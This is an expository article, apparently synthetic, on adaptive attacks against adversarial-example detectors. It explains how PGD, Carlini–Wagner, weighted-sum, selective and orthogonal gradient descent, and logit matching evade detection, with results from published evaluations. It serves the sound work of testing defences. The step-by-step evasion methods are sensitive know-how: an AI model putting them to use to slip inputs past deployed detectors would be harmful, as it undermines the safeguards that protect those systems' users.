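# Adaptive attacks on adversarial-example detectors: AutoAttack, BPDA with expectation over transformation, and the minimum-margin attack

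## What a detector claims and what an attack on it must achieve

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. After researchers showed in 2013 that neural networks have this weakness, many tried to build classifiers that would still label the altered image correctly, but most of those attempts failed. Other researchers left the classifier unchanged and added a detector, which scores each input and rejects it as adversarial when the score passes a threshold. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten early detectors they examined, using attacks built for the purpose. Testing whether a newer detector does better requires a definition of a successful attack.

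### Classifiers, budgets and projected gradient descent

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind many of the experiments below, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. For an image $x$, a neural network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z(x)_1, \dots, z(x)_K$, and the predicted label $f(x)$ is the class with the largest one. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities,

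$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{z(x)_j}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss for an image with true label $y$ is $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$. The loss is near zero when the network puts almost all the probability on the true class, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

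A perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much the attacker may change the image, as measured by some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may move by at most 8 in either direction.

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step, which Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give for the $\ell_\infty$ case as

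$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign and moves each value by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ then pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. (The name says descent, although the attacker climbs the loss.)

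*GraphRectify* (2026), a detector paper, uses a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255. With these settings, if a pixel value was 100 in the original image and is 107 after a few steps, a positive gradient moves it to 109. The budget allows only 92 to 108, so the projection sets it to 108. Each step updates all 3,072 values this way at once, and after 10, 20 or 50 steps the attacker checks whether the label has changed. Against an undefended network, it nearly always has. In *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025), PGD at 8/255 reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92.49% on clean images to zero.

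This attack is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack chooses the wrong label in advance. Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) is targeted, and it searches for the smallest change that produces the chosen label rather than any change within a fixed budget. The average size of that change measures how hard the defence is to attack.

All of these methods need a gradient that guides the search towards an adversarial example. Some defences have obfuscated gradients, meaning their design makes the gradients missing, random or useless. PGD can then fail even though adversarial examples exist.

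### A score, a threshold and where the score comes from

A detector adds a score function $s(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$ to the classifier. The system rejects $x$ if $s(x) > \tau$ and otherwise returns the classifier's label. The designer chooses a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of clean inputs that the detector may wrongly reject, and sets $\tau$ to meet it using only clean images. Yun and colleagues sort $n$ clean calibration scores from low to high and set $\tau$ to the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha_{\mathrm{FPR}})\rceil$, where $\alpha_{\mathrm{FPR}}$ is the target rate. For 1,000 scores and a 5% target, that is the 951st score. If future clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, the probability of rejecting one is at most 5%, averaged over the draw of the calibration set.

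A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate may not give that rate on different clean images. Yun and colleagues measured 5.58% on held-out clean images, which is within sampling error of the 5% target, but 78.78% once they pixelated the clean images. Calibrating on the wrong data can also make a useless detector look excellent. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), one detector flagged every input that the attack had optimised to evade it, but its threshold had been set on the same data used to fit it. On fresh clean data its false-positive rate was 77%, so it was rejecting most inputs, attacked or not.

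Detectors compute their scores in very different ways. The most direct is to train a network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier itself an extra class for adversarial inputs, Gong and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no network, and Metzen and colleagues fed such a network the outputs of the classifier's inner layers.

Other detectors compute statistics of those inner layers instead of training a network to tell clean images from attacked ones. Feinman and colleagues measured how densely training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer, and treated low density as suspicious. Lee and colleagues fitted a distribution to each class and used the distance from it as the score. Both methods depend on attacked images landing in unusual regions of these layers. When Carlini and Wagner tested the density score on CIFAR-10,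 80% of their adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals, even though they had not yet tried to fool the detector.

A detector can also disturb the network or the input and measure how much the output changes. Feinman and colleagues ran the same image through the network many times with dropout, which switches off random units, and used the variance of the outputs as the score. A clean image should keep its label whichever units are off, while an adversarial image is expected to lie near a decision boundary, so its outputs should vary more.

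Other detectors denoise the input or reconstruct values, which is the opposite of disturbing the input. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, reduces the precision of the pixel values or smooths the image, then measures how the prediction changes. The detector of Yun and colleagues reconstructs values inside the network. Small auxiliary networks, trained only on clean images, estimate each inner layer's values from the last layer's, and large errors concentrated in a few layers raise the score. The full score, called RLT, also measures how the output changes under mild image transformations, so this detector belongs partly with those that disturb the input.

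Finally, two-sample tests judge a batch of inputs instead of a single one. Grosse and colleagues took a set of images, assumed to be either all clean or all adversarial, and compared it with a set known to be clean. They used the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic for testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. Carlini and Wagner found that the test failed to detect their attack even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in the set. *USAD* (2026) proposes a newer statistic of this type and tests it against an attacker who perturbs the whole batch together. An attack must evade such a detector with the batch as a whole, so the definitions below, which concern one input at a time, need adjusting.

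### The attacker's task

Against a system with a per-input detector, the attacker has a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and needs an image $x'$ for which three things hold at once:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad s(x') \le \tau.$$

An attack on a detector succeeds if the change stays within the budget, the classifier mislabels the image, and the detector accepts it. Without the last condition, this is the older task of attacking only the classifier. Every solution to the full task also solves the older one, but some solutions to the older task fail the full one. PGD on the cross-entropy loss does nothing to keep the detector's score low, so it ends at some misclassified image within the budget that the detector accepts only by luck. The detector's decision on that one image is weak evidence of whether acceptable images exist nearby.

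The gap can be very large. *TriScore* (2026) describes a detector for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data) and also tests it on adversarial images, using four image classifiers and a threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate. The table gives the percentage of images that were both misclassified and undetected, first for an attack on the classifier alone and then for the best attack that also lowered the detector's score.

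| Classifier | Attack on classifier alone | Detector's score in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The classifier-only attack overstated robustness and also put the systems in the wrong order. Swin-T looked safest in the first column but was the weakest in the second.

A static attack is made without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. AutoAttack is a fixed suite of four attacks, and the minimum-margin attack pushes the true class's logit below that of a likely rival class. As published, both are static with respect to a detector because their objectives do not include the detector's decision.

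Carlini and Wagner's experiments show the difference on the extra-class detector of Grosse and colleagues. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the detector caught 98.5% of the adversarial images that the C&W attack had produced against the original, undefended classifier. When they ran the same attack on the defended network, including its extra class, it succeeded every time. The only protection the detector added was an increase of about 10% in the average $\ell_2$ change, from 2.05 to 2.26. The strength of a static attack also matters. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of the images from simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. Against static C&W images, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of clean images.

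Tests also differ in what the attacker can see. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box test as one where the attacker has full access to the classifier and the defence, but not to the random draws that the defence will make at test time. In a black-box test, the attacker can't see the internals, and either queries the system or attacks a substitute model, hoping the attack also works on the real one. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker uses a substitute. This attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, and trains another on different data. Carlini and Wagner run this test only when a static attack has failed and a white-box adaptive attack has succeeded, because in every other case those two results already determine the outcome.

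An attack can be white-box with respect to the classifier but blind to the detector, and some authors have called such a test white-box without qualification, which invites confusion. An attack can also be both black-box and static. Yun and colleagues ran one such attack, SimBA, which made 1,000 queries to the classifier's outputs and none to the detector's score. It cut the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.54%, but the system with the detector withstood it on 97.62% of inputs at 5% FPR. This result is a useful check on the classifier's gradients but weak evidence about the detector, because the attack was not designed to evade it.

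### Counting successes

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. After the attack, the classifier mislabels 800 of them. The detector accepts 240 of those 800 and rejects the other 560.

Four quantities describe this run. Classification success is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Conditional evasion, the share of the *misclassified* images that the detector accepts, is 240 out of 800, or 30%. Joint success, the share of all attacked images that are both misclassified and accepted, is the product:

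$$0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.24.$$

Robust accuracy is the remaining 76%, the share of images on which the attack failed, either because the classifier still labelled the image correctly or because the detector flagged it.

An author could report this run as "70% detected", since the detector rejected 560 of the 800 misclassified images, or as "76% robust", which is a share of all 1,000 images. Both are true, but neither figure shows how the attack failed. In a second run, the attacker puts more weight on evasion, so only 300 images are misclassified but the detector accepts 270 of them. The detection rate falls from 70% to 10%, while joint success rises only from 24% to 27%. A reader who saw only the detection rates would think the second attack far more dangerous, and one who saw only the misclassification rates, 80% and 30%, would think the opposite.

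Robust accuracy in this form still means very little without the FPR, because it leaves out the clean images that the detector rejects. A detector that rejects everything scores 100%, and a real detector can raise its score by rejecting more images. Under one adaptive attack, Yun and colleagues' system had 20.72% robust accuracy at 5% FPR and 68.53% at 50% FPR, but the share of clean images that it both accepted and labelled correctly fell from about 89% to about 49%.

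Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, includes this penalty in the definition of robust risk with detection. An image counts as a failure if the system rejects or mislabels the clean version, or if it accepts and mislabels any version within the budget. If a detector rejects 50 of the 1,000 clean images in the example above, robust accuracy stays at 76% when all 50 are among the 240 joint successes and drops to 71% when none are. For papers that report only error rates, Tramèr gets an upper bound on the risk by adding the false-positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs missed and the classifier's ordinary error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the reported rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which imply a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%. The implied accuracy may be higher because the sum can count the same image twice.

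His definition also covers *every* image within the budget, whereas an experiment tests only the images its attack finds. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack refutes a defence, but the defender has to show that no attack works. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, up to sampling error, and a stronger attack can only lower the measured figure.

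Many detector papers instead lead with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of adversarial inputs caught against the FPR as the threshold moves, and the area equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. The AUC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. If every adversarial image scores just below a threshold set for 5% FPR, each one outscores 95% of clean images, so the AUC is 0.95 even though the detector catches none of them. An adaptive attack can produce scores like these, because the attacker has no reason to push the score any lower than the threshold requires. Tramèr left out defences that published only an AUC because he could not derive a useful bound on robust risk from it. Carlini and Wagner ask authors to report at least the share of adversarial inputs caught at 1% FPR.

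Even at a fixed threshold, a weak attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. With the same CIFAR-10 classifier, 8/255 budget and 5% FPR, Yun and colleagues measured 99.27% robust accuracy when PGD attacked the classifier alone. When PGD attacked the classifier and the RLT score together, robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on how heavily the attack weighted the score.

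## Writing one objective for the classifier and the detector

PGD tries to maximize whatever function the attacker gives it, so the attack's strength depends on how closely that function tracks success in fooling both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner call constructing this function the most difficult step of an adaptive attack.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why a detector makes the objective harder to write. Against a classifier alone, the attacker has to meet a simple condition, staying within the budget, and a complicated one, getting a wrong label. PGD meets the simple condition by projection and turns the complicated one into a function to maximize. A detector adds another complicated condition, $s(x') \le \tau$. Nobody knows how to project an image onto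 the set that a neural network accepts, so the attacker has to combine both complicated conditions into a single direction at every step.

### Reading the defence before attacking it

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences. The designers of almost all of them had already run an adaptive attack, but the team's stronger attacks reduced every defence's accuracy to well below the claimed figure. The team used no new techniques. They read each paper and its source code, wrote down hypotheses about why the original attack might have failed, and revised the loss whenever their own attack did not work. They then listed the recurring themes.

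Above all, they kept their attacks simple. They started with ordinary gradient ascent on a suitable loss and added to it only if that failed, partly because a simple attack is easier to debug. They also recommend attacking the full defence, including any preprocessing of the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack on a blurring defence by Li and Li shows why. The defence averages each 3 by 3 block of pixels before classifying the image, which undid 80% of the low-confidence adversarial images from a static C&W attack. Averaging neighbouring pixels is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur and the classifier as one network and attacked that. The average change they needed was no larger than for the undefended classifier.

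Reading the defence sometimes shows that the attacker hardly needs a detector term. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a sum of patterns, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. On MNIST, adversarial images had unusually large weights on the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits and slightly positive after an attack. An attack that changed only the first components went undetected. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, they found no difference between clean and adversarial images for the detector to use.

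For complicated defences, Tramèr and colleagues advise targeting the one or two components that matter. One of the thirteen defences they studied, a generative classifier by Li and colleagues, combines three networks, four terms in each class score, random sampling and a detector. Tramèr's team first hypothesised that attacking just one of the four terms might be enough, and that an image that fooled the classifier would need only slight adjustment to fool the detector too.

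This advice is compatible with attacking the full defence if the attacker checks every result against the whole system. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) attacked feature squeezing in this way. The version tested compares the predictions for the input image, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colour levels. The attack took gradients only through the input image and the smoothed copy, because rounding the colours destroys gradient information. It kept an image only if the full three-way comparison accepted it, and it succeeded on every test image. The average $\ell_2$ change was 4.76 on MNIST, against 1.38 without a defence, and 0.601 on CIFAR-10, against 0.214.

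Another theme is that the loss should be consistent, so that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can end at an image that fails. Yin and colleagues' defence has one detector per class, each trained on attacked images. In one version, an ordinary classifier predicts a class, and the system accepts the image only if that class's detector gives it a high enough score. The designers' own adaptive attack first changed the predicted label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes. If the classifier now labels a cat as a dog, the system consults only the dog detector, but the loss can keep rising because the truck detector's score is rising.

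Tramèr and colleagues fixed this by choosing a target class $t$ in advance. Writing $h_t$ for that class's detector score, they maximised

$$L(x',t) = \begin{cases} m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x') < \kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad m_t(x') = z(x')_t - \max_{i \ne t} z(x')_i .$$

The attack raises the target's logit until it leads all the others by a small constant $\kappa$, then tries to fool the only detector that the system will use. It runs 100 PGD steps for each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result. At a 5% false-positive rate, it reduced robust accuracy to 11%, compared with 30% under the designers' attack.

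Another version of the defence has no separate classifier and predicts whichever class has the highest detector score. Its designers had attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes, but the true class's score can rise by the same amount, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A targeted loss that first made the target class's detector score the highest lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

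The same example illustrates the advice to adapt the objective, since a targeted loss is sometimes easier to write correctly than an untargeted one. Another adaptation, copying the logits of an ordinary image from another class, defeated several detectors. Tramèr and colleagues also advise trying more than one optimiser, because an attack that only queries the model can do better than a gradient attack when the gradients are poor. If a defence includes adversarial training (training on attacked images), its designers should generate those images with a strong adaptive attack.

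### Adding the detector's score to the loss

The most direct way to bring in the detector is to subtract its score from the classifier's loss and maximise

$$J_\lambda(x') = L(x',y) - \lambda\, s(x'),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much evasion counts relative to misclassification. Carlini and Wagner used a variant of this sum against Feinman and colleagues' density detector. Their attack minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant $c$ times a loss, and they added to that loss the penalty

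$$\max\big(s(x') - m,\ 0\big).$$

Here $s$ is the negative logarithm of the density, and $m$ is its median over the training images. The penalty drops to zero once the attacked image looks as typical as the median training image, so lowering $s$ further doesn't improve the objective.

They ran this attack in two phases, first fooling the classifier alone and then starting from the resulting image with the penalty added, which let them use a different $c$ in each phase. To save time, they estimated the density from 100 randomly chosen training images, less than 5% of the total. The attack worked on MNIST, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. This was one of the strongest results among the ten detectors.

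A weighted sum can work well over a range of weights, as it did against Yun and colleagues' detector. It can also fail badly when the two goals conflict. Take an image with only two pixel values, so that every direction of change is a pair of numbers. Suppose that $a = (1, 0)$ is the direction that helps misclassification most and $b = (-0.8, 0.6)$ is the one that helps evasion most, both with length one. A small step in direction $d$ advances misclassification in proportion to $d \cdot a$ and evasion in proportion to $d \cdot b$. Since $a \cdot b = -0.8$, a step that serves only one goal undoes much of the other. The weighted sum moves along $a + \lambda b$:

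| Weight on evasion | Direction | Effect on misclassification | Effect on evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.3) | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 1.2) | −0.6 | +1.2 |

A weight of 0.5 harms evasion and a weight of 2 harms misclassification. Only weights between 0.8 and 1.25 advance both goals. If the detector's gradient were ten times as long, the workable range would shrink to 0.08 to 0.125, so a weight of 1 would be far too large. Gradient lengths and angles differ between images and change during an attack on a single image, so a weight that works at the first step may not work by the last.

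Bryniarski and colleagues call the typical result perturbation waste. The attack uses its limited perturbation budget to push one condition far past the point where it holds, while the other still fails. For example, it might end at an image that the detector scores as entirely ordinary but the classifier still labels correctly. In the worst case, no single weight works throughout the attack.

Adding more terms makes the problem worse. Hu and colleagues' detector applies two tests. The first adds random noise to the image and rejects the image if the predicted probabilities change a lot, which catches images close to a decision boundary. The second counts the attack steps needed to change the label and rejects the image if there are too many, which catches images the classifier is unusually confident about. Hu and colleagues' own adaptive attack summed one term for misclassification, one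 for stability under noise and two for the step count. Only the misclassification term had a weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four terms at once, and suspected that the misclassification term would dominate. They instead broke the defence by making an adversarial image that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then searching the straight line between it and the original for a point that passed both tests.

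### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

Carlini and Wagner also found a way to avoid the separate detector term. Suppose a detector has an output $d(x)$ that is positive when it flags the image and negative when it accepts it. They combined it with the classifier's $K$ logits into a new function with $K+1$ classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le K,\\ \big(d(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j z(x)_j & \text{if } i = K+1.\end{cases}$$

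If the largest logit is 10 and the detector outputs 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and becomes the prediction. If the detector outputs −0.2, the extra class scores 8 and the classifier's prediction is unchanged. This works only if the largest logit is positive. The attacker then runs an ordinary targeted attack on $G$ toward one of the $K$ real classes. Any image that $G$ assigns to the target class has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

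The C&W attack uses binary search to find a constant $c$ that balances the size of the change against the loss. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude as the image changes, no single value of $c$ works throughout. Probabilities vary that much, but logits usually vary by about one order of magnitude, so Carlini and Wagner built $G$ from logits and kept it mostly linear. With this $G$, their attack succeeded every time against Gong and colleagues' separate detector network. It also defeated the detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to the classifier's inner layers.

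The attack did not work against the dropout detector, which still caught 60% of the attacked images. The attack was adaptive and used full knowledge of the detector, but a tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the defence was robust. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the detector's score. Feinman and colleagues compute the variance from probabilities, so $G$ no longer had a stable scale and the search for $c$ failed.

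They replaced $G$ with the ordinary attack loss, averaged over several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off. This loss does not contain the variance, but if every copy gives the image the target label, the outputs agree and the variance is small. The attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The table summarises their results on all ten detectors. Where it gives two numbers, the first is the average $\ell_2$ change without the defence and the second is the average with it.

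| Detector | Attack that defeated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class in the classifier | C&W on the defended network | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network on the image | C&W on $G$ | MNIST: 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Separate network on inner layers | C&W on $G$ | CIFAR-10: 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Changes only to the first components | Undetected on MNIST; no signal on CIFAR-10 |
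| Classifier on a reduced image | C&W on that classifier | MNIST: weaker than almost any standard convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | Static C&W | 92% (MNIST) and 98% (CIFAR-10) of clean images rejected |
| Two-sample test | Static C&W | No detection |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Density penalty, in two phases | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.81; static C&W enough on CIFAR-10 |
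| Variance under dropout | Loss averaged over fixed copies | MNIST: 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10: about five times larger, at 1.1 |
| Blurring | C&W through the blur | No increase |

Carlini and Wagner considered only the dropout detector not completely broken, although even the larger change on CIFAR-10 was too small to see. Most of the successful objectives also worked against a detector the attacker could not inspect. When they attacked a copy of the extra-class defence trained on the other half of the data, 98% of the images also fooled the real one, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended model. For the dropout detector, 90% of the images transferred, and making the change 15% larger raised this to 98%.

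### Attacking several detectors at once

If single detectors fail, a designer might run several and reject an image when any of them flags it. The extra-class function handles this with one alteration. He combined the detectors of Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues on CIFAR-10, using the density score for the last, and set

$$d(x) = \max_j d_j(x).$$

The maximum is negative only if all three detectors accept the image, so an attack on $G$ that reaches a real class evades all three. The average change rose from 0.11 to 0.18 but was still invisible.

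Part of the reason is that many of the same images fool all three detectors. Attacks built against Metzen and colleagues' detector alone also fooled Gong and colleagues' detector 51% of the time and the density detector 92% of the time. Images built to fool the density detector evaded the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Adding the density detector to either of the others therefore makes the attacker's task only slightly harder.

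Another ensemble in the same thesis, proposed by Abbasi and Gagné, combines a general classifier with specialists that each cover only some of the classes, and treats low average confidence as a sign of attack. The attack objective simply added up the losses of every classifier that covered the target class, and the ensemble classified all the resulting MNIST images as the target class with high confidence. The average change was 3.87, compared with 3.65 for equally confident attacks on a single classifier. The sum probably caused fewer problems here because every term was the same kind of loss and pushed towards the same class.

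### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight $\lambda$ altogether. Their selective gradient descent checks the current label before each step. If the classifier does not yet give the target class, the step follows the classifier's gradient alone. Once it does, the step follows the detector's gradient alone. With $a$ and $b$ again as the helpful directions for misclassification and evasion, the rule is

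$$d = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } f(x') \ne t,\\ b & \text{if } f(x') = t.\end{cases}$$

The two-part loss that Tramèr and colleagues used against the per-class detectors follows the same idea, with the constant $\kappa$ as a small safety margin. Each method optimizes against the detector only once the classifier outputs a label the attacker wants, and doesn't depend on the relative lengths of the two gradients.

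With selective descent, a step that improves one objective can still reverse progress on the other. In the example above, a step along $a$ gains 1 on misclassification and loses 0.8 on evasion, while a step along $b$ gains 1 on evasion and loses 0.8 on misclassification. After one step along each, the attack has moved by (0.2, 0.6) and gained only 0.2 on each objective.

Orthogonal gradient descent reduces this loss. Before taking a step for one goal, it removes the part of the direction that affects the other:

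$$a_\perp = a - \frac{a \cdot b}{b \cdot b}\, b .$$

In the example, $a \cdot b = -0.8$ and $b \cdot b = 1$, so

$$a_\perp = (1, 0) + 0.8\,(-0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48).$$

This direction advances misclassification by 0.36 and leaves evasion unchanged, since $0.36 \times (-0.8) + 0.48 \times 0.6 = 0$. The matching step for evasion is (0, 0.6), which gains 0.36 on evasion and leaves misclassification unchanged. One step of each kind now gains 0.36 on both goals instead of 0.2. (The formula printed in the paper has the projection the other way round, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.)

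The cancellation holds only to first order, for steps small enough that the gradients barely change. It also requires stepping along the direction itself. The common $\ell_\infty$ form of PGD keeps only the signs, which would turn (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1) and worsen evasion by 0.2. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves no direction to step in.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken, three on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training, so that attacks tend to converge on them, and flags images whose inner activations match those the patterns produce. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a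 second one that is given a transformed version of the image. The ImageNet detector borrows from steganalysis, the search for hidden messages in images, and looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any misclassification. The table gives the percentage of images that were classified as the target class and not detected, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The second column gives the success rates from the original papers.

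| Detector | Original result | Selective, 5% FPR | Orthogonal, 5% FPR | Selective, 50% FPR | Orthogonal, 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

With the more usual budget of 8/255, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded on at least 99.6% of images at a 5% false-positive rate. The designers of the honeypot defence and of Dense Layer Analysis checked the adversarial images and confirmed that they worked. The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues did not attack the detector exactly as published. They made the pixel statistics differentiable and replaced the original ensemble of classifiers with a small neural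 network trained on those statistics. Their result therefore shows that the statistics are a poor basis for detection.

Neither method is always better. Orthogonal descent did much better at the strict 50% threshold on the honeypot and Sensitivity Inconsistency detectors, but selective descent was more than twice as successful against Dense Layer Analysis at the small budget. A tester who ran only the orthogonal version against that detector would have concluded that it stopped most attacks. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly, because another defence may need a different way to avoid waste.

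### A recent test on vision-language models

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied these ideas to a detector for vision-language models, which map images and text to vectors, called embeddings, in a shared space. The detector compares an image's embedding with those of a batch of clean reference images, on the theory that attacks push embeddings away from the region where clean ones lie. One version, k-NN, uses the average distance to the ten nearest reference points. Another, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses those distances to estimate how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the image.

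The main adaptive attack maximises the original attack loss minus 0.1 times the detector's score. That score depends on which clean images are in the reference batch, so the attack is built with one batch and tested with another. This keeps it from exploiting quirks of the test batch, which a real attacker would not know.

The table shows the AUC, as a percentage, before and after the attack accounted for the detector. An AUC of 50 is no better than guessing. The task is matching images with captions from two collections, Flickr30k and COCO, and the attack changes only the image.

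| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 99.99 to 67.82 | 99.97 to 74.47 | 98.45 to 83.81 | 99.54 to 93.14 |
| CLIP with ViT-B/16 | 100 to 61.16 | 100 to 68.44 | 99.37 to 31.56 | 99.98 to 83.82 |
| ALBEF | 99.75 to 51.38 | 98.54 to 71.53 | 94.99 to 71.78 | 91.80 to 89.86 |
| TCL | 96.10 to 51.27 | 98.01 to 74.19 | 90.88 to 77.15 | 89.32 to 88.70 |

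Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, but that is hard to accept for the k-NN version, which the weighted-sum attack reduced almost to guessing for two of the four models on Flickr30k. LID held up much better on COCO, but on Flickr30k its AUC for one CLIP model fell to 31.56, so attacked images usually scored as more ordinary than clean ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also ran selective gradient descent, which alternates between the attack's original goal and evasion, and report that the detector withstood it. If so, selective descent was a weaker attack than the weighted sum against k-NN on Flickr30k.

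Some of the other results suggest that the weighted sum was too weak against LID. In attacks on the combined image-and-text embedding of ALBEF on Flickr30k, the AUC rose from 74.26 to 89.83 when the objective included the detector's score. For TCL it rose from 84.72 to 91.83. Some of the difference may come from the reference batches, which held 64 images in the original test on these two models and 32 in the adaptive one. But an attacker who knows the detector can always use the static attack instead, so an adaptive attack that is easier to detect is not evidence that the detector is robust. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues fixed the weight at 0.1, and a search over other weights would be the natural next test.

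## Making an adversarial input look ordinary to the detector

Many detectors respond to traces of one kind of attack, not to a property that all adversarial images share. PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out, even after the label has changed, so it tends to produce an image that the classifier mislabels with unusually high confidence. Attacks that search for the smallest change, such as C&W, stop just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class barely leads and a little random noise can restore the original label. A detector can catch either sign, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows this can produce images with neither.

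Several groups have measured the traces PGD leaves. *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) reports that on ImageNet, PGD usually raised the average of an image's logits. In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) measured the $\ell_2$ distance from CIFAR-10 images to the nearest decision boundary. It averaged 0.37 for PGD images and 0.27 for clean ones, so PGD images were on average slightly deeper inside the wrong class than clean images were inside the right one. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) presents a detector for such traces and acknowledges that logit matching, the attack described next, breaks one of the conditions the detector depends on.

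### Matching a clean image from another class

To match logits, the attacker picks a clean image $x_t$ that the classifier assigns to some wrong class $t$, and runs PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

Suppose a clean picture of a dog has logits of 2 for cat, 9 for dog and 1 for truck, so dog leads cat by 7. Starting from a picture of a cat, PGD might produce an input where dog leads by 30, and C&W one where dog leads by 0.1. Logit matching tries to reproduce the clean dog picture's logits of 2, 9 and 1, including the lead of 7.

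If the match is exact, the classifier returns the label $t$, and any detector that uses only the logits gives $x'$ the same score as $x_t$. The attacker can check in advance that the detector accepts $x_t$, as it does for about 95% of clean images at a 5% false-positive rate. The attacker can therefore minimize one distance to both cause misclassification and evade the detector, with no weight $\lambda$ to tune.

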